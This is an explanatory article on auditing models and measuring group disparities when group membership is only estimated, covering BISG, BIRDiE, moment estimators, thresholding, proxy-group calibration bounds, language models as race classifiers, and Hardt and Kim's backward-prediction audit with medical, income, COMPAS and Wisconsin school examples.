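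E[pY]/E[p] − E[Y | G = 1] = E[(p − G)Y]/E[G] = −E[Cov(G, Y | p)]/E[G].

Weighting is therefore correct if membership and the outcome are unrelated among people with the same score. In the coin population, the covariance between membership and the outcome is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.048 at either score. Dividing by 0.5 gives an error of 0.096, so weighting returns 0.604 instead of 0.7.

McCartan and colleagues take a version of this formula from a 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues, with surname and location in place of the score. They conclude that if Black applicants are less likely than white applicants to get a loan at every combination of surname and location, weighting understates the overall gap in approval rates.

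The weighted gap and the moment estimator have the same numerator, the covariance of the score p and the outcome. The weighted gap divides it by the variance of G, which is 0.25 here, and the moment estimator divides it by the variance of p, which is 0.09. The smaller denominator removes the bias but increases sampling noise. In this population, the moment estimator needs about three times as many cases as an estimate from recorded groups to reach the same precision.

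### Adding the controls

With controls, the moment estimator depends on two assumptions in addition to the condition on the scores. The constant-gap assumption requires membership to change the average outcome by the same amount τ at every value of the controls. The exclusion assumption requires the score to carry no further information about the average outcome once the group and the controls are known. Together they give

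E[Y | G, p, X] = μ(X) + τG,

where μ(X) is the average outcome of non-members with controls X. Averaging over G, and using E[G | p, X] = p, gives

E[Y | p, X] = μ(X) + τp.

Among people with the same controls, the average outcome is a straight line in the score, and its slope is the gap. To find the slope, let m(X) be the average outcome and r(X) the average score at each value of the controls. Averaging the last equation over p gives m(X) = μ(X) + τ·r(X), and subtracting this removes μ:

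E[Y − m(X) | p, X] = τ(p − r(X)).

Multiplying both sides by p − r(X) and averaging over everyone gives

τ = E[(p − r(X))(Y − m(X))] / V*, where V* = E[(p − r(X))²].

V* is the variance left in the scores after accounting for the controls. Without controls, the calculation is the same as in the table.

If the gap isn't constant, the formula returns an average that gives more weight to people whose scores vary more. Suppose the gap is 0.1 among low-income borrowers and 0.5 among an equal number of high-income borrowers. If scores have four times as much variance among the low-income borrowers, the estimate is (4 × 0.1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.18, although the average gap is 0.3.

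### When the address affects the outcome

The exclusion assumption is hard to defend for BISG because the score depends on the address, and an address can affect a loan directly. House prices might fall in one neighbourhood, or its main employer might close, whatever the race of the people who live there.

The coin population shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose membership doesn't affect the outcome at a given address, but neighbourhood conditions make the outcome rate 0.4 + 0.3p. The outcome rates are again 0.46 and 0.64, so the data on scores and outcomes are the same as before. But the true gap is now only 0.108, and it exists because members live in high-score neighbourhoods more often.

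| | Only membership matters | Only the address matters |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.3 | 0.108 |
| Weighting | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Thresholding | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Moment estimator | 0.3 | 0.3 |

No amount of this data can show which column is right. Thresholding gives an estimate that is too low in one column and too high in the other, which fits McCartan and colleagues' remark that its bias has no consistent direction. The second column also shows one way BISG could overestimate racial disparities, as Greengard and Gelman say earlier studies found it did in mortgage applications.

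An analyst can reduce the problem by also controlling for location, so as to compare people in the same area whose surnames give them different scores. McCartan and colleagues build a statistical model called BIRDiE on this idea. It assumes that among people of the same race in the same area, surnames are unrelated to the outcome. That assumption would fail if lenders discriminated by name, or if outcomes differed between Asian borrowers of Indian and Chinese descent.

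North Carolina records voters' race, so BIRDiE's estimates could be tested there against the true figures. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular method using BISG alone gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and BIRDiE gave 48.5.

BIRDiE does worse when location matters and the analyst leaves it out of the outcome model. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) used BIRDiE without location in the outcome model to estimate racial gaps in turnout and in living in a higher-income neighbourhood. BISG alone understated these gaps, while BIRDiE overstated them, as the moment estimator does in the second column.

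The error in an estimated gap can be much larger than the gap itself. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) extends the method to several groups and tests it on census data for 30,162 people. Kurbucz hid their race and estimated it from features such as occupation, family relationship and region. He then estimated racial gaps in having a high income, controlling for age, education and sex. For the combination of gaps on which the scores were most informative, the estimate was 0.034 and the true value was 0.028. For the combination on which they were least informative, the estimate was −0.584 and the true value was −0.079.

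The scores passed his calibration checks, so he suspects the exclusion assumption. That is plausible, since occupation helps to determine income whatever a person's race. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this problem, because the new score is still a function of the old one and can carry the same information about the outcome. It can even increase the bias. If d is the direct effect that comes with the score, the bias for a single group is

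E[(p − r(X))·d] / V*,

and in Kurbucz's audits, recalibration reduced the variation in the scores.

### When the controls determine the score

Adding controls also leaves less variation in the score. If the score depends only on the address and the analyst controls for the address, everyone with the same controls has the same score. Then p = r(X), so V* is zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

No other formula can recover the gap from the same data without further assumptions. Suppose everyone has a score of 0.5 and the overall outcome rate is 0.55. Both groups could have a rate of 0.55, or the rates could be 0.7 and 0.4, or even 1 and 0.1, so the gap could be anything from −0.9 to 0.9. Kurbucz proves a general version of this result by constructing alternative group memberships that fit the observed data equally well but have different gaps.

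The scores must therefore use information that the audit doesn't control for. Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, calls this the most important design rule. Switching to another kind of classifier doesn't help if its features are the same as the controls. Adding random noise to the scores raises V*, but the noise is unrelated to membership, so it carries no information about the gap.

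Estimates become imprecise long before V* reaches zero. In Kurbucz's simulations with 1,000 cases and a true gap of 1, the typical error was 0.16 when V* was 0.056, and 2.6 when V* was 0.002. The confidence intervals widened and still contained the true value about 95% of the time. An analyst can detect this problem before looking at any outcomes by computing V* from the scores and controls.

### Errors in the scores

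The moment estimator worked well in Kurbucz's simulations when all the assumptions held. With 5,000 cases and a true gap of 1, its average error was −0.005. This version fitted m(X) and r(X) on different cases from the ones it applied them to. A version that used the same cases for both steps overestimated the gap by 0.12 on average.

Small calibration errors can cause more bias. In one simulation, the true chance of membership was 0.05 higher than the score for scores above one half and 0.05 lower for scores below it. The average estimate was about 1.43, while the true value was 1.

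That figure comes from a version of the estimator that analysts can't use in practice, because it subtracts the average outcomes that would occur if the scores were calibrated. Analysts can only subtract the actual averages. Kurbucz proves that the bias is then at most |τ|δ/√V*, where δ is the largest calibration error. In this simulation the limit is about 0.35, still a third of the true gap.

The same error matters less when scores vary more. Suppose the true chances of membership in the coin population were 0.15 and 0.85 instead of the stated 0.2 and 0.8. The outcome rates would be 0.445 and 0.655, so the estimated gap would be 0.21/0.6 = 0.35 instead of 0.3. If every score were too high by the same amount, the slope would not change and the estimate would still be correct. Miscalibrated scores alone also can't produce an estimated gap when the true gap is zero.

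### Replacing scores with labels

Thresholding is popular because it produces an ordinary column of group labels. If the assumptions behind the moment estimator hold, Kurbucz's companion paper on thresholding shows how much of the gap survives when the analyst uses labels in place of scores. The estimate converges to κτ. Without controls,

κ = Cov(label, p) / Var(label).

In the coin population, κ is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, and multiplying it by 0.3 gives the 0.18 in the table. With controls, the analyst first subtracts the average label and score at each value of the controls. The analyst can compute κ without outcomes or recorded groups.

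In the paper's simulations, κ was 0.25 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.15 with a threshold of 0.95, so thresholding lost at least three quarters of the gap. Dropping the uncertain cases didn't solve the problem. A cutoff of 0.95 left an average of only 57 of 3,000 cases and gave a mean squared error of 21.9, compared with 0.048 for the moment estimator on all cases.

Thresholding can also make a wrong answer look precise. In simulations with four groups, Kurbucz assigned each case to its most likely group. The resulting 95% confidence intervals were 39% narrower than those from the full scores, but only 1% of them contained the true value.

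The companion paper uses these results to give a rule for choosing a method. If a small sample with recorded groups gives a smaller standard error than the moment estimator, the paper recommends using that sample alone. Otherwise, it recommends using the scores directly if κ is far from 1 at every threshold under consideration. If κ is close to 1, labels are also acceptable.

The small sample often wins. In one set of simulations, 500 cases with recorded groups gave a lower mean squared error than 2,000 cases with scores at every level of score variation, by factors of 1.7 to 394. (Kurbucz writes that the moment estimator wins in the most favourable setting, but the reported ratio of 1.7 means that it loses there as well.)

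The labelled sample alone also did best in the paper's test on census-income data. The hidden group was people earning more than $50,000 a year, the outcome was years of education, and the controls were age, sex and weekly hours. With everyone's group known, high earners had 2.02 more years of education than others with the same controls. The moment estimator overestimated this gap by 0.87 to 1.19 years, depending on the size of the labelled sample. Thresholding at 0.5 underestimated it by 0.16 to 0.44 years.

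Kurbucz blames the moment estimator's error on the difficulty of estimating m(X) and r(X).

The error may also have arisen because the exclusion assumption failed. The scores used occupation, which is related to education even among people in the same income group, and the error grew as the classifier had more labelled training data. The rule for choosing a method compares standard errors, so it can't detect this kind of bias. Comparing the moment estimate with the estimate from the labelled sample would reveal it.

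### Checking a model on a hidden group

The gap τ compares people with the same controls, whereas weak calibration concerns a group's overall average. The same assumptions give that average too:

E[Y | G = 1] = τ + E[p·μ(X)]/E[p], where μ(X) = m(X) − τ·r(X).

In the coin population, μ is 0.55 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the average outcome for members is 0.7.

To check the mean condition, the analyst also needs the model's average prediction for members. Here weighting is the right method, provided that the scores are correct among people with the same prediction. Membership then tells us nothing more about the prediction once we know the score, so

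E[h | G = 1] = E[p·h]/E[p].

The best predictor given the inputs has an average prediction of 0.604 for members, which is 0.096 below their average outcome of 0.7. We can calculate this gap even though nobody recorded who the members are.

The moment estimator fails when applied to the residuals Y − h, because the predictions rise with the score among members and non-members alike, which violates the exclusion assumption for the residuals. In the coin population, the best predictor's residuals average zero at both scores, so the estimator wrongly detects no error in either group.

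The product condition is harder to check for the same reason. Applying the moment estimator to the product Y·h gives 0.476 for members, but the true average is 0.423.

### Bounding the error instead

An analyst who doubts these assumptions can settle for an upper limit on the calibration error. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, replace the unknown membership G with a yes-or-no guess Ĝ. They assume only that someone with access to recorded groups has measured how often the guess is wrong. If e is that error rate and MSE is the model's mean squared error, then

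|E[G(Y − h)]| ≤ |E[Ĝ(Y − h)]| + min(e, √(e·MSE)).

The two expectations differ by E[(G − Ĝ)(Y − h)]. Only misclassified people contribute to this difference, and a prediction between 0 and 1 is never wrong by more than 1, so the difference is at most e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the other bound. A similar bound holds for the calibration error within a group.

The bound holds but can be very loose. In the coin population, thresholding at 0.5 misclassifies 20% of people. The best predictor has no average error in the guessed group, so the bound is 0.2. Members make up half the population, so the bound allows the average prediction for them to be off by up to 0.4. The actual error is 0.096.

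Bharti and colleagues show that correcting a model on the guessed groups can lower the bound. They used decision trees to predict income, public health insurance and a lung condition visible on chest X-rays:

| Prediction task | Hidden attributes | Bound before correction | Bound after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

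These are substantial improvements, but a bound of 0.13 still permits any error in a group with 13% of the population. A reduced bound also doesn't prove that the error in the true group has fallen. The best predictor in the coin population is already perfectly calibrated on the guessed groups, so this correction would leave its error of 0.096 unchanged.

### Language models as membership scorers

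Better guesses would tighten these bounds, and language models now guess race from names more accurately than BISG. Dasanaike gave several models the full names and counties of 10,000 voters in each of Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. In Florida, Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 83.8% correctly, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG that also uses first and middle names. The improvement was largest for Black voters, from 67.0% to 81.7%.

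Dasanaike also tested 35 language models on smaller samples from four states. Thirty of them beat standard BISG in every state. With reasoning at its lowest setting, only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the version with full names in all four.

But an audit needs probabilities, and many of these models return only a label. GPT-4o provides them, but in Florida their expected calibration error was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for BISG. Dasanaike reduced the error to 0.03 by training a simple classifier on labels from a language model. The comparison may be unfair to BISG because it starts from each county's actual racial composition, while the main samples contained equal numbers of each race.

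BISG labels Black voters as white more often in richer neighbourhoods, an error that matters for lending. Its scores are therefore likely to violate Kurbucz's condition when income is a control. Using Gemini, a language model, roughly halved this tendency to mislabel Black voters more often in richer areas in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, but not in Florida. It did not help for Hispanic voters.

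Even the well-calibrated classifier gave poor estimates of racial gaps when Dasanaike drew each voter's race at random from its probabilities. The estimates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for turnout and neighbourhood income, and by 24.5 points for party registration. None of the six confidence intervals for party registration contained the true gap. This method ignores any link between race and the outcome among people with the same score, so it has the same bias as weighting. BIRDiE estimated the party gap more accurately than any other method in the comparison when Dasanaike instead applied it to probabilities from a classifier that used only names.

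## Auditing a model without outcome data

Hardt and Kim use weak calibration to support an audit of how far a model repeats what people's backgrounds already predict. The auditor knows each case's group W and the model's prediction h(X), where X is the model's inputs, but has no outcomes. The outcomes may be years away, or the model's owner may not release them.

Suppose two lending models are equally accurate. One raises an applicant's predicted risk after missed payments. The other infers from the application what kind of household the person grew up in, and predicts the default rate for that background. Hardt and Kim argue that the difference matters when someone acts on the predictions. With the second model, choosing people by score has no advantage over choosing them by background.

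### Backward and forward prediction

At one extreme, a model is a pure backward predictor if its predictions are independent of the outcomes within every group, and at the other, it is a pure forward predictor if its predictions are independent of the group.

In the standard population, the model that predicts the group mean is a pure backward predictor because it gives everyone in a group the same number. The type-average model, which predicts 0.35 for low types and 0.75 for high types in both groups, is a pure forward predictor. The model that predicts the true chances is neither.

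Despite their names, the definitions of forward and backward predictors don't mention time or causes, so which model is which depends on the choice of W. If the auditor had used type as the grouping variable, the group-mean model would be the forward predictor and the type-average model the backward one.

A backward predictor can give different scores to members of the same group, but those differences don't help predict outcomes. Hardt and Kim prove that replacing each person's prediction with one drawn at random from their group's predictions would leave the expected loss unchanged. Choosing people by such a score amounts to stereotyping by group and then picking at random within each group.

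### The two baselines and the steps of the audit

The backward prediction baseline is the loss of the best prediction of Y from W, so computing it requires outcome data. Under squared error, it is the average variance of the outcomes within groups, which is 0.225 in the standard population.

The backward rounding baseline is the loss of the best prediction of h(X) from W. Under squared error, it is the average variance of the *predictions* within groups:

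R = E[(h(X) − E[h(X) | W])²].

R is 0.04 for the true chances and zero for the group-mean model. The audit goes as follows:

1. Choose the background variables that make up W. This requires a judgement but no data.
2. Collect predictions and groups for a sample of cases. The auditor can run the model without seeing how it works.
3. Average the predictions in each group, using only the predictions and groups.
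4. Average the squared distances between the predictions and their group averages to get R, using the same data.
5. Divide R by the variance of all the predictions. This also requires no outcomes.
6. Establish that the model is weakly calibrated over W. This requires outcomes, or an argument that replaces them.

When the predictions are the true chances, their variance is 0.0625, of which 0.0225 comes from differences between group averages and 0.04 from differences within groups. If the model is weakly calibrated, its improvement over predicting 0.55 for everyone splits into the same two parts, so background accounts for 36% of it.

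Small groups make R too small, because each group's average is pulled toward its own few cases. With five cases per group, R is 20% too low on average. Dividing each group's sum of squares by n − 1 rather than n corrects this. Hardt and Kim's code instead learns to predict h(X) from W on half the cases and measures the error on the other half.

### Why variation within groups measures the gain

Hardt and Kim's Proposition 4 explains what R means for a weakly calibrated model. Let g stand for E[h(X) | W], the model's average prediction in a case's group, and let h stand for h(X). By the mean condition, g is also the group's average outcome. Start from

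Y − g = (Y − h) + (h − g).

Squaring both sides and averaging within a group gives

E[(Y − g)² | W] = E[(Y − h)² | W] + E[(h − g)² | W] + 2·E[(Y − h)(h − g) | W].

The last term is zero. Multiplied out, it contains E[(Y − h)h | W], which the product condition sets to zero, and g·E[Y − h | W], which the mean condition sets to zero. Averaging over the groups then leaves

R = E[(Y − g)²] − E[(Y − h)²].

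So R is how much lower the model's squared error is than that of the group means. Hardt and Kim call this "a sort of Pythagorean theorem".

R also equals the average covariance between predictions and outcomes within groups. The variance of the predictions in a group is E[h² | W] − g². The product condition gives E[h² | W] = E[Yh | W], and the mean condition gives g² = E[Y | W]·E[h | W]. The variance therefore equals E[Yh | W] − E[Y | W]·E[h | W], which is the covariance within the group.

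Under the true chances in the standard population, predicting each group's mean gives a squared error of 0.225, and the model's squared error is 0.04 lower, at 0.185. The covariance is 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04 in group A and 0.53 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.04 in group B. The predictions in each group lie 0.2 from their average, so their variance is also 0.04.

Comparing two models' errors would reveal less, because a forward and a backward predictor can be about equally accurate. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its group distinguishes them. The group-mean model doesn't change, so its error stays at 0.225. The type-average model now predicts 0.55 for everyone, and its error rises from 0.2075 to 0.2475.

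### Medical care, income and reoffending

Hardt and Kim tried the baselines on two US surveys and one commercial risk score. The first survey, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, provided data on 28,512 people in 2019. The models had to predict whether a person's medical visits, nights in hospital and days of home care would total more than three that year, which was true of 53% of people. The inputs were demographic data and answers from the first interview round of 2019.

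The study used random forests, gradient-boosted trees and logistic regressions, each trained with ten random seeds. The background variables were age, race, both together, or a full list of 17 demographic fields that also covered education, language and country of birth. Models trained on the full list alone performed nearly as well as models trained on everything, and the result was similar for all three kinds of model. The design is weakened by a target that covers the whole year, because some of the visits happened before the interview used to predict them.

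Inputs and outcomes are further apart in the second survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation, because the models used answers from the first wave of interviews to predict whether household income would exceed three times the poverty level in the second wave. The cleaned data had 39,720 rows and 54 columns. Here the full set of background variables was age, gender, race, education, marital status and citizenship. Hardt and Kim conclude that background contributed significantly to the models' accuracy in the surveys.

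The third case is COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. The audit had no access to the score's training data and used only each defendant's decile score, some background facts and a record of whether the person reoffended within two years. The number of prior convictions alone appeared to account for all of the score's predictive power.

COMPAS is the closest of the three to a real audit, but it used outcome data, because Hardt and Kim first fitted a model that turned the score into a prediction of reoffending. This recalibration should make the predictions roughly right on average among all defendants with the same score, but it doesn't guarantee weak calibration over race or prior convictions. Everyone with a score of 7 gets the same new prediction, even if those with many convictions reoffend more often than those with few. The type-average model has the same problem. It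 is already classically calibrated, so refitting it to outcomes changes nothing, and its average prediction is still off by 0.15 in both groups.

The survey results also used outcomes. For the main charts, Hardt and Kim learned the rounding rule from background variables and outcomes, then tested it against the model's predictions. Their appendix gives the version that learns from predictions alone. They treat the two as equivalent, which is reasonable if the models are close to weakly calibrated. The studies are good evidence that background predicts these outcomes well, but weaker evidence that an auditor could have discovered this without outcome data.

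### A school early-warning system

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines a system that Wisconsin launched in 2012 to predict which pupils would fail to graduate from high school on time. The data covered about 215,000 eighth-graders whose outcomes were known. About 90% of the state's pupils graduate on time. Nearly 97% of those the system labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

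To measure how much of this depended on individual information, they trained two new boosted-tree models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on about 40,000. One used only facts about the school and district, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. The other also used the pupil's attendance, test scores, discipline record, race and gender.

| | School and district only | All features |
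|---|---|---|
| Graduation rate of the 11% with the lowest predictions | 68% | 61% |
| Average attendance of that 11% | 91% | 88% |
| Share of boys in that 11% | 52.5% | nearly 63% |

Individual features lowered the squared error by 0.005, or 9.6%. If the full model is weakly calibrated over school environments, Proposition 4 implies that its predictions have an average variance of about 0.005 within an environment, or a standard deviation of 0.07. This fits Perdomo and colleagues' finding that in most schools, nearly all pupils received almost the same predicted chance. They attribute this to segregation between districts, which leaves pupils within a school alike in background and results.

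They conclude that Wisconsin could choose pupils for help by school and district with no loss. Their argument assumes that help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by a fixed amount, such as five percentage points, unless the chance is already close to 100%. Helping the lowest 11% of the test pupils, about 4,400 people, would then lead to about 220 more graduates under either method.

The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. About 39% of the pupils chosen with all features fail to graduate on time, compared with 32% of those chosen by environment. An intervention that prevented the same fraction of these failures in each group would prevent about 22% more in the first group. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that pupils in the second group may respond better to help, since they are closer to graduating. They also acknowledge that choosing by environment passes over struggling pupils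 in good districts. Hardt and Kim cite the study as a case of backward prediction. That fairly describes where most of the accuracy comes from, but the model with all features isn't a pure backward predictor.

The state's own scores were too poorly calibrated for this audit. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that a pupil with a score of 60 resembles earlier pupils who graduated on time 60% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores consistently understated the chance of graduating, and by different amounts for different groups. Among pupils with a true graduation rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of around 35 and non-White pupils had scores closer to 60. An auditor who averaged the scores by race would have underestimated both groups' graduation rates, with the larger error for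 White pupils. The two new models were close to calibrated, including among non-White pupils and those who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches.

### The premise that needs outcomes

Three models of the standard population have the same R. The table also shows C, the average within-group covariance between each model's predictions and the outcomes. An auditor can't compute C without outcome data.

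| Model | R | C | Squared error | Gain over the group means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.185 | 0.04 |
| Type average | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.2075 | 0.0175 |
| Swapped | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.345 | −0.12 |

The audit gives the right gain only for the first model. The swapped model, which exchanges the two types' chances within each group, is much worse than the group means. But within each group its predictions take the same values as the true chances, equally often, so no calculation that uses only predictions and groups can distinguish the two models.

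The general formula for the gain is

gain over the group means = 2C − R − E[d(W)²],

where d(W) is the gap between a group's average outcome and its average prediction. Weak calibration makes C equal to R and every gap zero, so only R remains. For the type-average model, the gaps of 0.15 take away 0.0225. For the swapped model, the negative covariance turns a supposed gain of 0.04 into a loss of 0.12.

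Researchers have met the same difficulty when estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled data. One proposal is to estimate error from how often two separately trained neural networks disagree. This rate equals their expected error if the networks are suitably calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is "circular", because checking calibration on the new data requires the labels that the method was meant to avoid needing. They also found that calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful.

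An auditor can check weak calibration on last year's cases, for which outcomes exist, but the result applies to current cases only under an assumption about what has changed since. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that one can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data from old labelled data and new unlabelled data only if the assumptions about what has changed also determine the chance of each outcome given the inputs.

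For example, suppose half of last year's cases had an input of 1 and an 80% chance of the outcome, while the other half had an input of 0 and a 20% chance, and the model predicts these chances. This year, 65% of cases have an input of 1, so the average prediction is 59%. If the chance for each input hasn't changed, the outcome rate is also 59%. But if the outcome has become more common, and the share of cases with an input of 1 hasn't changed among those with the outcome or among those without it, the outcome rate must be 75%. The unlabelled data fit both explanations equally well.

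Another problem is that predictions can influence outcomes. Hardt and Kim count it as an advantage that R is unaffected by such influence, but its interpretation may still change. If schools successfully help every pupil with a low score, those pupils graduate more often than predicted and the model is no longer weakly calibrated. This effect would be hard to measure in Wisconsin because, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. However, it can hardly explain the errors in those scores. Perdomo and colleagues estimate that labeling a pupil high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12, whereas the scores were off by as much as 45 points.

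### What an auditor can still use

Some findings don't depend on weak calibration. If R is zero, everyone in a group gets the same prediction, and the model is a pure backward predictor whatever the outcomes are. The auditor can also test whether a model is a pure forward predictor, because that definition involves only predictions and groups.

A small R that isn't zero still limits the gain. For yes-or-no outcomes, the variance of the outcomes is at most 1/4, so C is at most √R/2 and the gain is at most √R − R. This limit is far looser than the estimate under weak calibration. With R = 0.0001, the gain could be as large as 0.0099. The earlier model that predicts 0.49 where the outcome is always no and 0.51 where it is always yes reaches this limit. Its predictions separate the two outcomes perfectly but differ by only 0.02, so a small R doesn't prove that a model lacks individual information.

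The limit is more useful for models that answer only yes or no. Suppose a classifier gives its less common answer to 5% of each group. It agrees 95% of the time with a rule that gives everyone in the group the more common answer, so it can be right at most 5 percentage points more often than that rule. Its advantage over the best rule based on the group is also at most 5 points, because the best rule is at least as accurate. Proposition 4 gives a similar limit for the covariance between answers and outcomes, which is at most q(1 − q) if a share q of the group gets the less common answer. Hardt and Kim state it for classifiers that meet their confidence condition, but this limit holds for any classifier with yes-or-no outcomes. The covariance reaches the limit, which equals the variance of the answers, when every answer is correct.

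If a statistical office publishes default rates by region, an auditor can use them to help check the mean condition by comparing them with the average predictions, without seeing any individual's outcome. The product condition requires outcomes matched to predictions, but a modest labelled sample may be enough for a rough answer. The slope of outcomes on predictions within groups is b = C/R. If the mean condition holds, the gain is (2b − 1)R, so a slope between 0.8 and 1.2 puts the gain between 0.6R and 1.4R, and a slope below 0.5 means that the model is worse than the group means. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) also combines a few labels with many unlabelled cases, and reviews the different assumptions behind methods that use no labels.

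With labelled cases, an auditor can easily measure a classifier's covariance by randomly shuffling outcomes within each group. Hardt and Kim prove that shuffling raises the error rate by exactly twice the average covariance. For example, a classifier that predicts yes for everyone in the standard population except the low types in A has an error rate of 30%. Shuffling raises it to 40%, so the average covariance is 0.05.

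### Forward prediction and demographic parity

A pure forward predictor has the same average prediction in every group, so it can't be weakly calibrated when the groups' average outcomes differ. In that case, R doesn't measure its gain.

When W is a sensitive attribute such as race, forward prediction is the same as demographic parity. Hardt and Kim move a model towards parity by subtracting each group's average prediction from the predictions for that group. Applied to the true chances, this leaves −0.2 for low types and 0.2 for high types in both groups. Adding back the overall mean of 0.55 gives 0.35 and 0.75, which is the type-average model. The squared error rises by 0.0225, the variance of the group means. Subtracting only half of each group's average would halve the difference between the groups' average predictions and raise the error by about 0.0056.

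Subtraction equalises only the average predictions, so decisions can still differ between groups. Suppose the types in B had chances of 0.6 and 0.8 instead. The adjusted predictions would be 0.35 and 0.75 in A, and 0.45 and 0.65 in B. A cutoff of 0.7 would then select half of A and nobody in B.

Full parity doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes an organisation that looks for talent but doesn't understand a group's culture. It may select the right number of people from the group but choose the wrong ones. An organisation could also choose unqualified members on purpose, to justify discriminating against the group later. So a large R relative to the variance of all predictions doesn't show that a model is fair. Hardt and Kim don't regard backward prediction as inherently wrong, but they want people to know how much of it a model does before basing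 policy on its predictions. Where a model does a lot of it, they would rather direct help at the background conditions than at individuals.
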